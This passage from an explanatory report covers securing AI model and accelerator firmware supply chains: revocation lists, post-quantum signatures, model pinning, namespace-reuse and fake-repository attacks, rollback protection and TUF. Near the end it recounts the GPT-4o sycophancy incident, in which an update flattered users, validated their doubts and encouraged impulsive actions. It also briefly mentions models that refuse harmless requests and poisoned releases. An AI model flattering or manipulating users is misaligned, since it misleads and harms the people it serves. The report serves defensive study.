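ESET reported the shims to CERT/CC on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June, nearly four months later. The revocation was originally planned for 19 May. Nine days after the revocation, CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) described another group of programs and advised administrators to update dbx to block those too.

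A published revocation still has to reach each PC. Binarly's *From Trust to Trouble* found that Microsoft, device makers and Linux users relied on different copies of the revocation list. The copy on the website of the UEFI Forum, the industry group responsible for the UEFI standard, had been out of date for six months.

A company that revokes a boot program still in use could leave many of its computers unable to start. According to SecurityWeek, CERT/CC advises administrators to update their boot programs and certificates before dbx, since the wrong order may cause a PC to reject newly updated software.

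PCs also have little space for revocations, typically only 32 kB. The 2020 response to BootHole, a single group of flaws, used 10 kB of it for 150 hashes and three certificates. Microsoft and Linux developers therefore now also revoke by version, which blocks every release below a given number at once.

Secure Boot ignores the expiry date of signing certificates, so a certificate's expiry doesn't block old boot programs. Microsoft's 2011 certificate for other companies' boot programs expired on 27 June 2026, but programs signed under it still run unless the revocation list (dbx) forbids them.

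Attackers have used these delays. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) describes malware that starts before Windows by exploiting a flaw from 2022. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that the attackers used it after gaining administrator access to diplomatic networks in Central Asia.

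*What the BlackX bootkit means for patched Windows PCs* (Owen, 2026) summarizes press coverage of Kaspersky's findings. Every victim was running fully patched Windows, but the patch doesn't revoke the certificate behind the vulnerable files. An administrator has to revoke it separately, by hand. An auditor who knows that a PC is fully patched therefore still knows little about whether it would accept the old files.

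The dbx list covers programs that run while the PC starts, not the firmware a driver later loads into an NPU. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm don't describe an equivalent list in the accelerator documents discussed above. An owner who installs Intel's latest NPU driver gets corrected firmware but can't tell from those documents whether the chip would refuse the faulty version if malware put it back.

### Keys that outlive their algorithm

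Chipmakers often store the public key used to check firmware, or a hash of that key, in read-only memory or in fuses that the factory can set only once, so that attackers can't replace it. The vendor can't replace it either. Some chips have room for spare keys, but a spare doesn't help if the code in read-only memory supports only an algorithm that has since become unsafe.

Most firmware signatures use RSA or ECDSA. Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key in either system, then sign firmware that every chip that trusts the public key would accept. No publicly known machine is large enough, but a server card sold in 2026 may still be running in the mid-2030s. FAARM has the same weakness because its main design uses ECDSA.

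Model signatures are easier to replace than firmware signatures. A publisher can re-sign an old manifest with a new algorithm, and users can update the program that verifies it, without changing the weights or buying new hardware.

NIST has approved several signature systems that it expects to withstand quantum computers. The simplest kind uses only hashes. To sign one bit, the signer picks two secret random numbers, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes their hashes. To sign a 0, the signer reveals the first number. Anyone can hash it and check that it matches the published hash, but nobody can work backward from the other hash to sign a 1. The signer repeats this for each of the 256 bits in a file's hash.

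Each set of secret numbers is safe to use only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the numbers and an attacker could combine the revealed numbers to sign a different file. Practical systems such as LMS and XMSS therefore prepare many one-time keys and join them in a Merkle tree, so the chip needs to store only one short public key.

The vendor has to keep an exact record of which one-time keys it has used. Restoring an old backup of the signing system could cause it to use a key twice. Keeping this record would be hard for a web server that signs thousands of messages an hour, but firmware vendors sign few releases and can do so in one secure place. With 1,024 one-time keys, a vendor could sign a release every week for almost 20 years. A third hash-based system, SLH-DSA, needs no such record, but its signatures are longer.

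NIST standardized ML-DSA in 2024. Its security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-DSA doesn't limit the number of signatures or require a record of past ones, so it suits a vendor that wants one system for firmware, drivers and models.

| System | What its security depends on | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
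|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | Elliptic curves (a quantum computer could break it) | 64 | 64 |
| LMS, compact version with 1,024 signatures | A hash function | 56 | 1,452 |
| SLH-DSA, version with the shortest signatures | A hash function | 32 | 7,856 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Lattice problems | 2,592 | 4,627 |

All of these signatures are small compared with a firmware file. To save space, the chip can store only a hash of the larger ML-DSA key and receive the full key with each release.

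In 2022, the US National Security Agency told suppliers of national security systems to start switching to quantum-resistant algorithms immediately, to prefer them for signing software and firmware by 2025, and to use nothing else by 2030. Its Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 accepts LMS, XMSS and ML-DSA-87 signatures. A NIST draft from November 2024 would disallow RSA and ECDSA signatures in government systems generally after 2035. Neither document requires a company to change how NPU firmware is signed in consumer laptops, though chipmakers that also sell to the government have a reason to.

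Someone could still find a better attack on the lattice problems behind ML-DSA. NIST describes SLH-DSA as a backup in case ML-DSA proves vulnerable.

Lattice attacks may improve, which is a good reason to use LMS or XMSS for a key that a vendor can never replace, since neither depends on lattices. A vendor could also build in two keys from different signature schemes and have the chip require both signatures, so that an attacker would have to break both schemes. If the chip accepted either signature, breaking the weaker scheme would be enough.

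## Pinning the version that is loaded

A valid signature shows who published a model, but a publisher can sign a new version at any time. A machine that always loads the latest version will accept the new one before its owner has tested it. Pinning prevents this by fixing the exact version to load, so later changes at the source have no effect. It works only if the pin always refers to the same version, and most of the names people use for models can be reassigned to a different one.

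### Names that move and hashes that don't

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, and it refers to a Git repository that holds the model's files and their change history. Git calls each saved state of the repository a commit and identifies it by a hash, which depends on the files and the history before it. A branch, such as "main", is a name that moves to the newest commit whenever someone adds one. A tag, such as "v1.0", marks a release, and people expect it to stay on the same commit.

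Git doesn't enforce the expectation that a tag will stay the same. In *Mutating the "Immutable"*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026) compared archived copies of public code repositories from 2016 to 2025 and found 10.2 million tag alterations in about 189,000 repositories, or 0.41% of those they could check. Most alterations were deletions, which usually cause an obvious error. But about 626,000 pointed an existing tag at something else, and 68% of those changed the files, so a program requesting the same tag would get different code. Attackers altered tags this way in tj-actions/changed-files, a component that many software projects run automatically.

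The study covers source code, so the rate for models may differ, but model repositories also use Git and their owners can move tags in the same way. Rapaport and colleagues also found 32 packages in Nixpkgs, a large software collection, that relied on altered tags, and confirmed build errors in seven. Nixpkgs records the expected hash of each package's source code. Without that hash, those packages could have been built from the changed code with no warning.

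### Pinning on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's loading functions take an optional `revision` argument, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Without it, they load the newest commit on the main branch. Only the full 40-character commit hash is a dependable pin. If the hub no longer has that commit, the load fails.

Custom code may need its own pin. When a model's Python files are in the same repository as its weights, `revision` pins both. But the configuration can point to code in a second repository, and Transformers has a separate argument for that, `code_revision`. It defaults to the newest version, so a user who pins only the weights may still run code that someone else has since changed.

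A commit hash protects against changes to the repository, but less against an intruder who controls the hub. Unless the loader recomputes the hash from the files it receives, the intruder can answer a request for one commit with the files from another. An owner can detect this substitution by recording the SHA-256 hash of every file after testing and comparing the hashes before each load. This also avoids relying on SHA-1, the older function that Git normally uses for commits. Researchers have constructed two files with the same SHA-1 hash, although nobody has publicly shown how to match the hash of an existing file.

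### Pinning in a container registry

Companies often distribute server software as container images stored in a registry. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's ModelPack specification (CNCF, 2025) defines how to package models in the same format. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers, can then attach a model to a program as a storage volume.

In container software, a digest is a hash, usually SHA-256. The package's manifest contains a digest for each part and has a digest of its own. A reference such as summarizer:latest can point to different packages over time, but a reference that ends in the manifest's digest always points to the same one. The software that downloads the package can hash the manifest, compare the result with the digest in the reference, and then check each part against the manifest. An intruder who controls the registry can't get a substitute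 past those checks, so a digest is a stronger pin than a commit hash that nobody recomputes.

ModelPack treats model files as "opaque binaries", so the digest covers a chat template as fully as the weights. However, the format includes no check of what the template does.

### A lock file for the whole machine

A pinned model can still behave differently after an update to the software or firmware beneath it. A lock file can prevent this by recording the exact versions of the model, software and firmware.

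Suppose a clinic uses a model to summarize patients' letters on a Linux workstation with an Intel NPU. After testing the whole system, its technician writes a lock file with these entries:

- For the weights, the repository's name, the full commit hash and the SHA-256 hash of each weights file.
- For the configuration, tokenizer and chat template, a SHA-256 hash each.
- For custom code, the word "none", so the startup script refuses any Python file in the model's folder.
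- For the runtime, its version and the hash of its installation package, with the same details for every library it needs.
- For the driver, version 1.26.0 and the hash of its package.
- For the firmware, the name and hash of the file that the driver loads.
- For the compiled model, the hash of the copy that the runtime saved during testing.

Each time the workstation starts, a script hashes the files and blocks the model from loading if any hash differs from its pinned value. Intel's driver looks for firmware under two filenames and uses the first one it finds, so the script should also confirm that no file exists under the name the clinic doesn't use.

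A new driver will probably change the firmware, and the runtime may have to compile the model again. The technician then has to test the new combination and replace several entries in the lock file together. This is more work than updating one line, but it prevents an untested mix of old and new layers. The clinic should sign the lock file, as it would any manifest, and keep the private key on another machine. An attacker with administrator rights could still disable the script.

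The technician couldn't write a useful entry for the models that Windows and Chrome replace automatically, because the owner can't choose to keep the old version.

A lock file can also miss a dependency that a pinned file refers to only by name. An adapter, such as a set of LoRA weights, may name its base model without giving a commit. The technician has to follow every such reference and pin what it leads to. Ordinary software has a similar problem. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) explains that lock files in npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, work only for finished applications, and that the maker of a component can't pass its lock file on to the projects that use it.

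### Deleted accounts and changed repositories

When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, showed that an attacker can register the old account name, create a model with the old model's name and wait for programs that still request that model.

If the original owner deleted the account without transferring the model, those programs fail until the attacker's model appears, which gives users some chance of noticing. A transfer is more dangerous because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working even after the owner deletes the old account. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the programs load the attacker's model without interruption.

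Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offer models from Hugging Face. They found models on both services whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their own servers. When they deployed it, they gained access to the environment running the model. On Vertex AI this was a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud, and on Azure they obtained the permissions of the model's endpoint. They also found vulnerable models on Kaggle, Google's data science site, and thousands of vulnerable open-source projects on GitHub, though they give no exact count.

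Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The scan should catch most abandoned names, but if it checks only whether an account exists, it could miss a name that an attacker registers within hours of the account's deletion. They also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describe no comparable fix from either and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

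A commit hash stops this attack because the attacker's repository won't contain the pinned commit unless the attacker copies it there, in which case users get the original files. Pinning doesn't keep the model available, so Saraf and Balassiano also recommend that organizations keep a scanned copy in storage they control.

Pinning also helps when the files change but the account stays the same. For example, ThreatRoundup reports that Mir2k replaced the chat templates in its GGUF models.

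### Choosing the wrong model

Pinning keeps the version the owner chose, even if that version is an impostor. In October 2026, Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, most of them posing as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of models from Alibaba. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes the findings. The attacker used seven accounts and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. If a user allowed a repository's custom code to run, the malicious program started before any weights loaded.

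The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no real model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it if someone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Scanners from Protect AI and JFrog missed the script because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats. Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

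The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, of which qwen2-tiny accounted for 28,412 by 28 October. Pluto warns that this isn't the number of infected servers, but there were victims. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, and its researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop six minutes later.

Someone who had pinned qwen2-tiny by its full commit hash would have loaded the same mining program every time. Checking beforehand that the account belonged to the real publisher, preferably through the publisher's own website, could have helped. Popularity is a poor substitute for this check because download counts can be faked. HiddenLayer's first notice about the fake Privacy Filter model described its 200,000 downloads as "likely artificially inflated".

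Users often keep models that scanners have flagged. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of them, or 22%, in more than 5,000 repositories. A model can be flagged just for using a risky format such as pickle, so these figures don't show how many of the models are malicious. But if a flagged model is malicious, a pin will keep it in use even after the publisher releases a clean version.

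Nguyen and colleagues also analyzed how 817 of the repositories used the models and found no code that checked where a model came from. Their method looks for recurring patterns, so it could have missed a few projects that do check, but the result is still good evidence that such checks are uncommon.

### How many projects pin their models

The most direct survey, *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), examined 401 popular GitHub projects that use models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub for their main functions. It looked for a model version in the loading code, then in the configuration and README files. Only 47 projects (12%) specified a version, always in the code.

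The share of projects with a dependable pin is probably lower, because Yasmin and colleagues counted version tags, which can move. But their method would miss projects that effectively pin a model by keeping their own copy. Most of the models date from 2019 to 2022, so newer projects may be more careful. Even if the true figure had since doubled, three-quarters of projects would still load whatever the publisher uploaded last.

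### The cost of staying on an old version

A pinned system doesn't receive security fixes until someone changes the pin. This delay usually matters little for weights, because publishers rarely release new weights to fix a security flaw. It can be serious for the layers beneath the weights. Intel, for example, fixed flaws in its NPU firmware in both February and May 2026.

Nobody seems to have measured this cost for models, but He and colleagues measured it for npm packages. They simulated a year of updates and compared pinning with accepting new versions automatically. As expected, projects that pinned their direct dependencies had more outdated and vulnerable code, but pinning also didn't reliably protect them from malicious updates. It could even increase that risk in projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, which made up about a quarter of the GitHub projects in the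 data.

The main reason is that a project can't pin the packages its dependencies choose, and npm may install several versions of the same package. Most models refer to few other repositories, so this result is weak evidence against pinning weights. It better supports locking every library the runtime depends on, including indirect dependencies. He et al. also found that if 100 carefully selected packages pinned their own dependencies, malicious updates would spread almost 30% less on average. Publishers of adapters could do something similar by naming an exact commit of the base model.

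One common remedy is an expiry date, after which the owner has to renew or replace the pin. On 4 March 2026, Hugging Face fixed the Transformers flaw that Pluto Security had found. An owner who had renewed a 90-day pin the day before would have kept the vulnerable version until 1 June. With a 30-day pin, they would have reviewed it by 2 April, well before the flaw appeared in the public vulnerability database on 24 May. In this case, a short expiry date would have worked better than waiting for an alert, but it requires a round of testing every month. The owner also has to decide what the server does when the pin expires. If it stops, there is an outage when no technician is available, and if it only prints a warning, people may ignore it.

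Staged updates, in which a few machines receive the new version first, catch crashes and obvious changes in behavior. They would have exposed a template that put a strange command in every reply, but probably not one that did so only after a rare phrase. Waiting a week to install an update gives outside researchers time to find an attack, but it also delays urgent fixes, so security updates to the runtime and driver need a faster process.

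Many organizations also name a person who must approve each change. That person can read a new template or Python file line by line, but can't read new weights that way. They can check the weights' signature and repeat the tests, which is useful but much weaker than a code review. Naming an approver also doesn't give that person time to do the work. Earlier studies cited by He and colleagues found that developers often failed to update pinned packages promptly, even when the packages had known vulnerabilities.

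Pinning models may be manageable because projects change them less often than libraries. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) studied 323 open-source projects and found that 406 of 2,814 release-to-release updates added, removed or replaced a model. Library changes were three times as common. But projects tended to add models without removing old ones, so the number of pins to review keeps growing.

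These remedies work best when each layer has its own schedule. An owner can reasonably keep the same weights for a year while reviewing the runtime, driver and firmware every month and whenever a vendor announces a security fix.

### Dated snapshots of hosted models

Many companies use models that run on the provider's servers, so they never receive the weights and have no file to hash. Providers often offer dated snapshots instead. OpenAI, for example, used the name gpt-4o-2024-08-06 for one version of GPT-4o, while the plain name gpt-4o could move to a newer version.

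A dated model name is more like a Git tag than a commit hash, because the provider decides what it refers to. If the provider keeps its promise not to change the model, customers get most of the practical benefit of pinning, since their software won't suddenly switch to a new one. But customers can't verify that the weights are the same. The provider could quantize the model to save money, or change the hidden instructions or filters around it, without changing the date in the name.

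Customers can check whether the loaded version has changed by sending the same test questions every day. The answers may vary even if the version hasn't changed, partly because the server batches requests differently, which affects rounding. A customer therefore needs many answers to detect a modest change.

Hosted models make pinning easier in one way, because the provider can update its drivers and firmware without changing the model. But the provider can also retire a snapshot, which forces the customer to move to another model by the provider's deadline. A company that needs to keep one exact version indefinitely has to choose a model with downloadable weights and store its own copy.

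## Rolling back without letting an attacker roll back

An owner who keeps the last working version of a model or driver can return to it when an update fails. Attackers also want to restore old versions, because a release with a known flaw still passes a signature check.

The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* explains what an attacker gains by rolling back a phone. Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in the current version of Android that gives them control of the kernel, but only until the phone restarts. They use that control to install an older, genuine version of Android, restart the phone into it, and exploit a flaw there that lets them keep control after later restarts. They then control the phone permanently and can switch off its updates.

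### Version floors

A version floor is a stored minimum version, and a machine refuses to load any image below it, even a signed one. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* (AVB) describes how phones do this. The signed data for each image includes a number called the rollback index. The device also stores an index, and the boot loader rejects any image whose index is lower than the stored one. An attacker can't raise the index on an old image without invalidating its signature. If different organizations sign different parts of the system, the device can store a separate index for each part, and every part has to pass.

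The stored number also needs protection. AVB requires storage in which the boot loader can detect tampering by the operating system. Some chips use fuses instead, permanently blowing one each time the floor rises. Fuses withstand an attacker who controls all the software, but a chip that has 32 of them and uses one per step can raise its floor only 32 times, and nobody can undo a mistaken increase.

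Suppose an accelerator runs firmware version 7. Version 5 has a known security flaw, which the vendor fixed in version 6. Version 7 adds features but no security fixes, and after a week the owner discovers that it makes one of their models give wrong results.

| Floor | Can an attacker restore version 5? | Can the owner return to version 6? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | Yes |
| 7 | No | No |

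The best floor here is 6, because version 6 is the oldest release without a known flaw. AVB lets a vendor set this floor because the rollback index is separate from the release number. Version 5 could have index 1, and versions 6 and 7 could share index 2. AVB's documentation says the index should rise as vendors find and fix security flaws, but it also advises raising it regularly, and one sample configuration uses the date of the latest security patch. With that configuration, each new patch date would prevent rollback to the previous release.

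The choice becomes harder if someone finds a security flaw in version 6 that version 7 fixes. The owner must then accept either the flaw or the broken model until the vendor releases version 8. The vendor could produce it fairly quickly by taking the code of version 6, adding only the security fix and signing the result as version 8. This works even if the floor is already at 7, but only the vendor has the signing key.

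Vendors err in both directions. Copperhead, which makes a security-focused version of Android, described device makers as reluctant to raise the floor for the earliest stages of startup, possibly because they wanted to test old releases with old firmware, but a floor gives no protection if it is never raised. At the other extreme, Notebookcheck reported that owners of certain motherboards, including some from Asus, couldn't reverse a BIOS update that fixed a security issue on AMD systems.

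Guidance on firmware is also looser than guidance on operating systems. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity* requires manufacturers to protect Android's own partitions against rollback, but says only that they "should" protect components with persistent firmware, such as a modem or camera. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, treats rollback protection for embedded devices as optional.

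### Two slots and a health check

Raising the floor as soon as an update arrives is risky, because the new version may not start. Many Android devices therefore have two sets of system partitions, called slots. The Android Open Source Project describes the unused slot as a fallback. An update proceeds as follows:

1. The updater writes the new version to the unused slot while the device keeps running from the other.
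2. The device restarts into the new slot.
3. A program called the update verifier checks the new slot and marks it as successful if the check finishes.
4. If the new slot repeatedly fails to start, the boot loader marks it as unbootable and returns to the old one.
5. At the first restart after a success, the boot loader raises the floor to the new version's index.

If the index has risen, the old slot can no longer boot after the fifth step, even though its files remain. That suits a system that rolls back only when an update fails immediately. For systems that let people roll back later, AVB recommends the highest floor that still allows every bootable slot to start. In an example from its documentation, slot A has indexes 42 and 101 and slot B has 43 and 103, so the floors are 42 and 101. This approach requires the boot loader to verify both slots at every start, which takes time, and an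 attacker can use any flaw in slot A until the next update overwrites it.

According to the Android Open Source Project, a slot counts as successful once the verifier finishes, so firmware that starts normally but makes an NPU multiply incorrectly could pass the health check. A better check for an accelerator would run a small model on fixed inputs and compare the results with known answers, allowing for rounding, before the device raises the minimum version it accepts.

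### Who can authorize a downgrade

The 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* distinguishes authentic updates, which come from the manufacturer, from authorized updates, which the device's owner has permitted. A signature check tends to conflate the two, but an old release that an attacker installs is authentic without being authorized. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* announced the final guidelines in May 2018.

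The NIST draft organizes its advice under protection, detection and recovery. Protection means accepting only authentic updates and being able to block an unauthorized return to a version with a known weakness. Detection means noticing when a device's firmware or important settings have been corrupted. Recovery means being able to restore a good copy, either automatically or with an administrator's help. NIST includes all three because protection may fail, or may be impractical on some devices.

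Recovery can undo protection if the backup is too old. NIST warns that a recovery policy might specify the version that the attacker has just exploited, in which case the attacker would break in again after each recovery. Overwriting the firmware can also destroy evidence of the attack, so NIST advises keeping a copy of the compromised image where practical.

For deliberate downgrades, NIST suggests requiring someone to be physically present, for example to press a button or move a jumper on the circuit board. Malware can't do either, and using a remote console doesn't count as being present. AVB similarly lets an owner unlock a phone after confirming the request on the device itself. Unlocking erases the owner's data and resets the stored indexes to zero. The phone then accepts old versions but displays a warning at every start.

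Requiring physical presence to authorize changes works well for a laptop but badly for a data center with thousands of accelerator cards. NIST allows professional administrators to authorize changes remotely with special credentials, which an attacker might steal. It also notes that a physical button offers no protection against a rogue administrator who can reach it.

### The Update Framework

A version floor takes effect when a machine loads a file. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software updaters, applies earlier, when the machine decides what to download. Work on TUF began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel that had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers.

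A TUF publisher signs small metadata files that describe the software, each with a version number and an expiry date. There are four main kinds:

- Root metadata lists the keys that may sign each kind of metadata.
- Targets metadata lists the hash and size of every file on offer.
- Snapshot metadata lists the current version number of each targets file.
- Timestamp metadata identifies the current snapshot. An automated process signs it again at short intervals.

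The updater first brings its root metadata up to date one version at a time, accepting each new version only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys have signed it. It then fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets metadata in that order, and checks each against the one before. Finally, it downloads the file and compares its hash with the one in the targets metadata.

Suppose a laptop has already accepted timestamp version 212. An attacker who controls a download server offers it last month's metadata, version 180, which has valid signatures and lists a vulnerable driver. The updater rejects it because 180 is lower than 212. It makes a similar comparison for the snapshot and targets metadata.

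The attacker could instead keep sending version 212, so that the laptop never receives notice of a security fix. This is called a freeze attack. The updater can't detect it from the version numbers, but it can from the expiry date, because it must not trust expired metadata. If each timestamp expires after one day, the laptop can detect the problem within a day, although it still can't get the update from that server. Detection depends on the laptop's clock being right, and the specification lists wrong clocks as an open problem.

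The timestamp key has to stay online, where it is easier to steal. A thief could use it to prolong a freeze until the snapshot metadata expired, but not to introduce a new file. TUF's designers want the keys that authenticate the files themselves to stay offline.

TUF still lets a publisher withdraw a bad release, because the metadata's version number is separate from the file's. If version 57 of the targets metadata lists driver 7 and that driver is faulty, the publisher can sign version 58 listing driver 6. Every updater accepts the older driver because the metadata listing it is newer. If an attacker replays version 56, which also lists driver 6, updaters reject it because they have already seen newer metadata.

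An attacker who steals enough keys can sign metadata with an enormous version number. Once the publisher regains control, its genuine updates have lower numbers, so updaters reject them as rollbacks. TUF calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the publisher replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys, which makes updaters delete their stored timestamp and snapshot metadata. A minimum version stored in fuses can't be reset this way, so an attacker who steals a firmware signing key might be able to lock a chip out of all its vendor's real releases.

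TUF protects only files that arrive through the updater. Malware with administrator rights can copy an old file straight into the folder where the driver looks for its firmware.

### Accelerators that take firmware from the host

An NPU that receives its firmware from the host at every start is easy to downgrade. The attacker replaces one file with an older signed release and restarts the chip. Enforcing a minimum firmware version in the driver wouldn't stop them, because they could replace the driver too. The NPU or a separate security processor has to enforce the minimum. This is supported by NIST's draft, which says that software running under the operating system must not be able to interfere with the components that verify firmware.

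The version checks in AMD's and Intel's drivers can't replace rollback protection, because they test only whether the driver and firmware are compatible. AMD's original check, in *[PATCH V3 4/5] accel/amdxdna*, requires the firmware's communication protocol to have the same major number as the driver's and a high enough minor number.

Intel's driver code, the Linux documentation for Qualcomm's card and Santan's account of AMD's NPU don't describe a security floor. Any of the three products could still have one in hardware, so a buyer who needs one should ask the vendor for written confirmation.

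A compatibility problem in early 2026 gives some indirect evidence about AMD. New NPU firmware for several AMD laptop chips reached the linux-firmware collection in February, and drivers already in use rejected it. Red Hat Bugzilla's *amdxdna probe failure leaves NPU in bad hardware state* describes one computer on which the driver rejected protocol version 7.2, the NPU failed to start, and the screen stayed blank after the machine woke from sleep. On 28 February radiomike, an Arch Linux user, reported in *update kernal amdxdna errors! [Solved]* (2026) that reverting one firmware package to its January version removed the errors.

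AMD's developers had considered compatibility beforehand. In a January email, Mario Limonciello advised supporting both firmware versions at least until the next long-term Linux kernel, and Hou replied that the updated driver did. But people with older kernels didn't have that driver, so Limonciello, in *amdnpu*, restored the old firmware files and moved the new ones to a different path. openSUSE's *Update to version 20260225 (git commit fb7d64e497d1)* (tiwai, 2026) included the restored files by 26 February. Hou (2026), in *[PATCH V2] accel/amdxdna*, proposed that the driver try the new file first and fall back to the previous version if loading fails.

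This is similar to a two-slot update, and it was a sensible repair. It also suggests that AMD hadn't set a floor above the older firmware, because a computer that switches between old and new kernels needs the chip to accept both files. The user's successful downgrade suggests the same. The chip could still have a floor, since the two releases could share a security version, as versions 6 and 7 do in the earlier example. If AMD later finds a serious flaw in the older firmware, deleting it from the Linux packages won't be enough, because attackers can keep a copy.

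### Rolling back the layers together

Rolling back one layer can break the layers that depend on it. In December 2025, a firmware update broke ROCm, AMD's software for running computations on its GPUs, for some Fedora Linux users. In Red Hat Bugzilla's *requesting updated build to fix issues with AMD APU platforms* (2025), a Fedora developer told a user to downgrade the firmware package. Twelve days later, a member of a user group for AMD's Strix Halo chip was still giving newcomers the same advice.

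The opposite mismatch, a new kernel with old firmware, can be just as disruptive. Ubuntu's *Boot hang on AMD Ryzen systems with Phoenix2 / Hawk Point 2* describes computers that stopped at a black screen after a kernel update. The new kernel sent the GPU's scheduler a command that the installed firmware didn't support. Restoring old firmware under a new kernel to fix a firmware problem could cause the same failure.

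Rolling back firmware can also break a compiled model. On AMD's NPU, a compiled model includes commands that the firmware executes, so a model compiled for new firmware might use a command that the old firmware lacks. The model could also run without an error and give wrong results, which would be harder to notice. The installed runtime also has to match the one that compiled and saved the model.

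Rolling back the whole tested combination is therefore safest. The clinic with the Intel workstation could keep its previous lock file and every file listed in it. If a driver update spoiled its summaries, the technician would stop the service, restore the old driver, firmware and runtime, and replace the saved compiled model with the copy from the earlier tests. They would repeat the tests before letting anyone use the system. Compiling the model again might work, but the result might not match the lock file.

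A full rollback can also bring back a security flaw. If the clinic went from Intel's driver 1.26.0 back to 1.24.0, it would again have the firmware flaw that Intel fixed in May 2026. An attacker needs local access to exploit that flaw, so the clinic might reasonably accept it for a few days while limiting who can log in. It should still set a date for leaving the old version.

TUF could help publishers prevent some mismatches. Its snapshot metadata stops an attacker from combining metadata that never existed together in one repository, and its targets metadata can include custom fields, such as the firmware version that a model needs. But TUF treats each repository separately and leaves the updater to reconcile them. On a laptop with a model from Microsoft and firmware from AMD, someone still has to test the combination.

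### When the fault is a model's behavior

Bad firmware often crashes, computes incorrectly or has a flaw that someone can describe precisely, but a bad model may run without errors and still give worse answers, refuse harmless requests or flatter its users. An owner should decide before an update which changes would justify rolling back, because it is easy to explain away a disappointing result afterward.

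One trigger could be a drop in the score on a fixed set of questions. Suppose the old model answers about 90% of 500 questions correctly. That score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points. A drop of two points could therefore be chance, but a drop of six almost certainly isn't. Other useful triggers include a rise in complaints or refusals, and any forbidden output, such as an unexpected command.

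Such tests find only the faults that someone thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal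 that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. After two days of monitoring early use and user feedback, it had concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old model back before paying users.

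OpenAI could do this for everyone because it had kept the earlier model and ran it on its own servers. A publisher of downloadable weights can replace the files on a hub, but everyone who downloaded them has to restore their own copy. The quick change to the system prompt is easier to imitate. A company that runs its own model can often edit the prompt in minutes while it prepares a full rollback, as long as someone tests the new prompt too.

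After the incident, OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, add tests for sycophancy and announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be minor, so a customer who noticed odd answers had less reason to suspect a new model.

### Whether models need a version floor

The GPT-4o case also shows why a firmware-style version floor can be harmful for models. The older version was better, and a floor that rose with every release would have blocked it. Such a floor would also block the earlier, unpoisoned versions if an attacker took over a publisher's account and released a poisoned model with the highest version number so far. When a particular model is known to be malicious, blocking its hash, as a revocation list does, is more precise than blocking every version below a number.

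A version floor makes more sense for the programs that come with a model, such as its loading code and chat template, because an old copy may contain a flaw that a later version fixed. The three basic checks in OpenSSF Model Signing don't enforce one, because an old release with a genuine signature passes them all. On Hugging Face, the `revision` argument lets a user request an old commit as easily as a new one, which a legitimate rollback requires.

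A publisher could add protection against rollback by distributing its models through TUF, which doesn't interpret the files it delivers and so works for weights as well as programs. Owners who choose their own versions could instead number their signed lock files and have the startup script refuse any file numbered below a stored minimum. They should raise that minimum only when an older combination has become unsafe, and store it where the account that runs the model can't change it.

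## Checking that a quantized model comes from the signed weights

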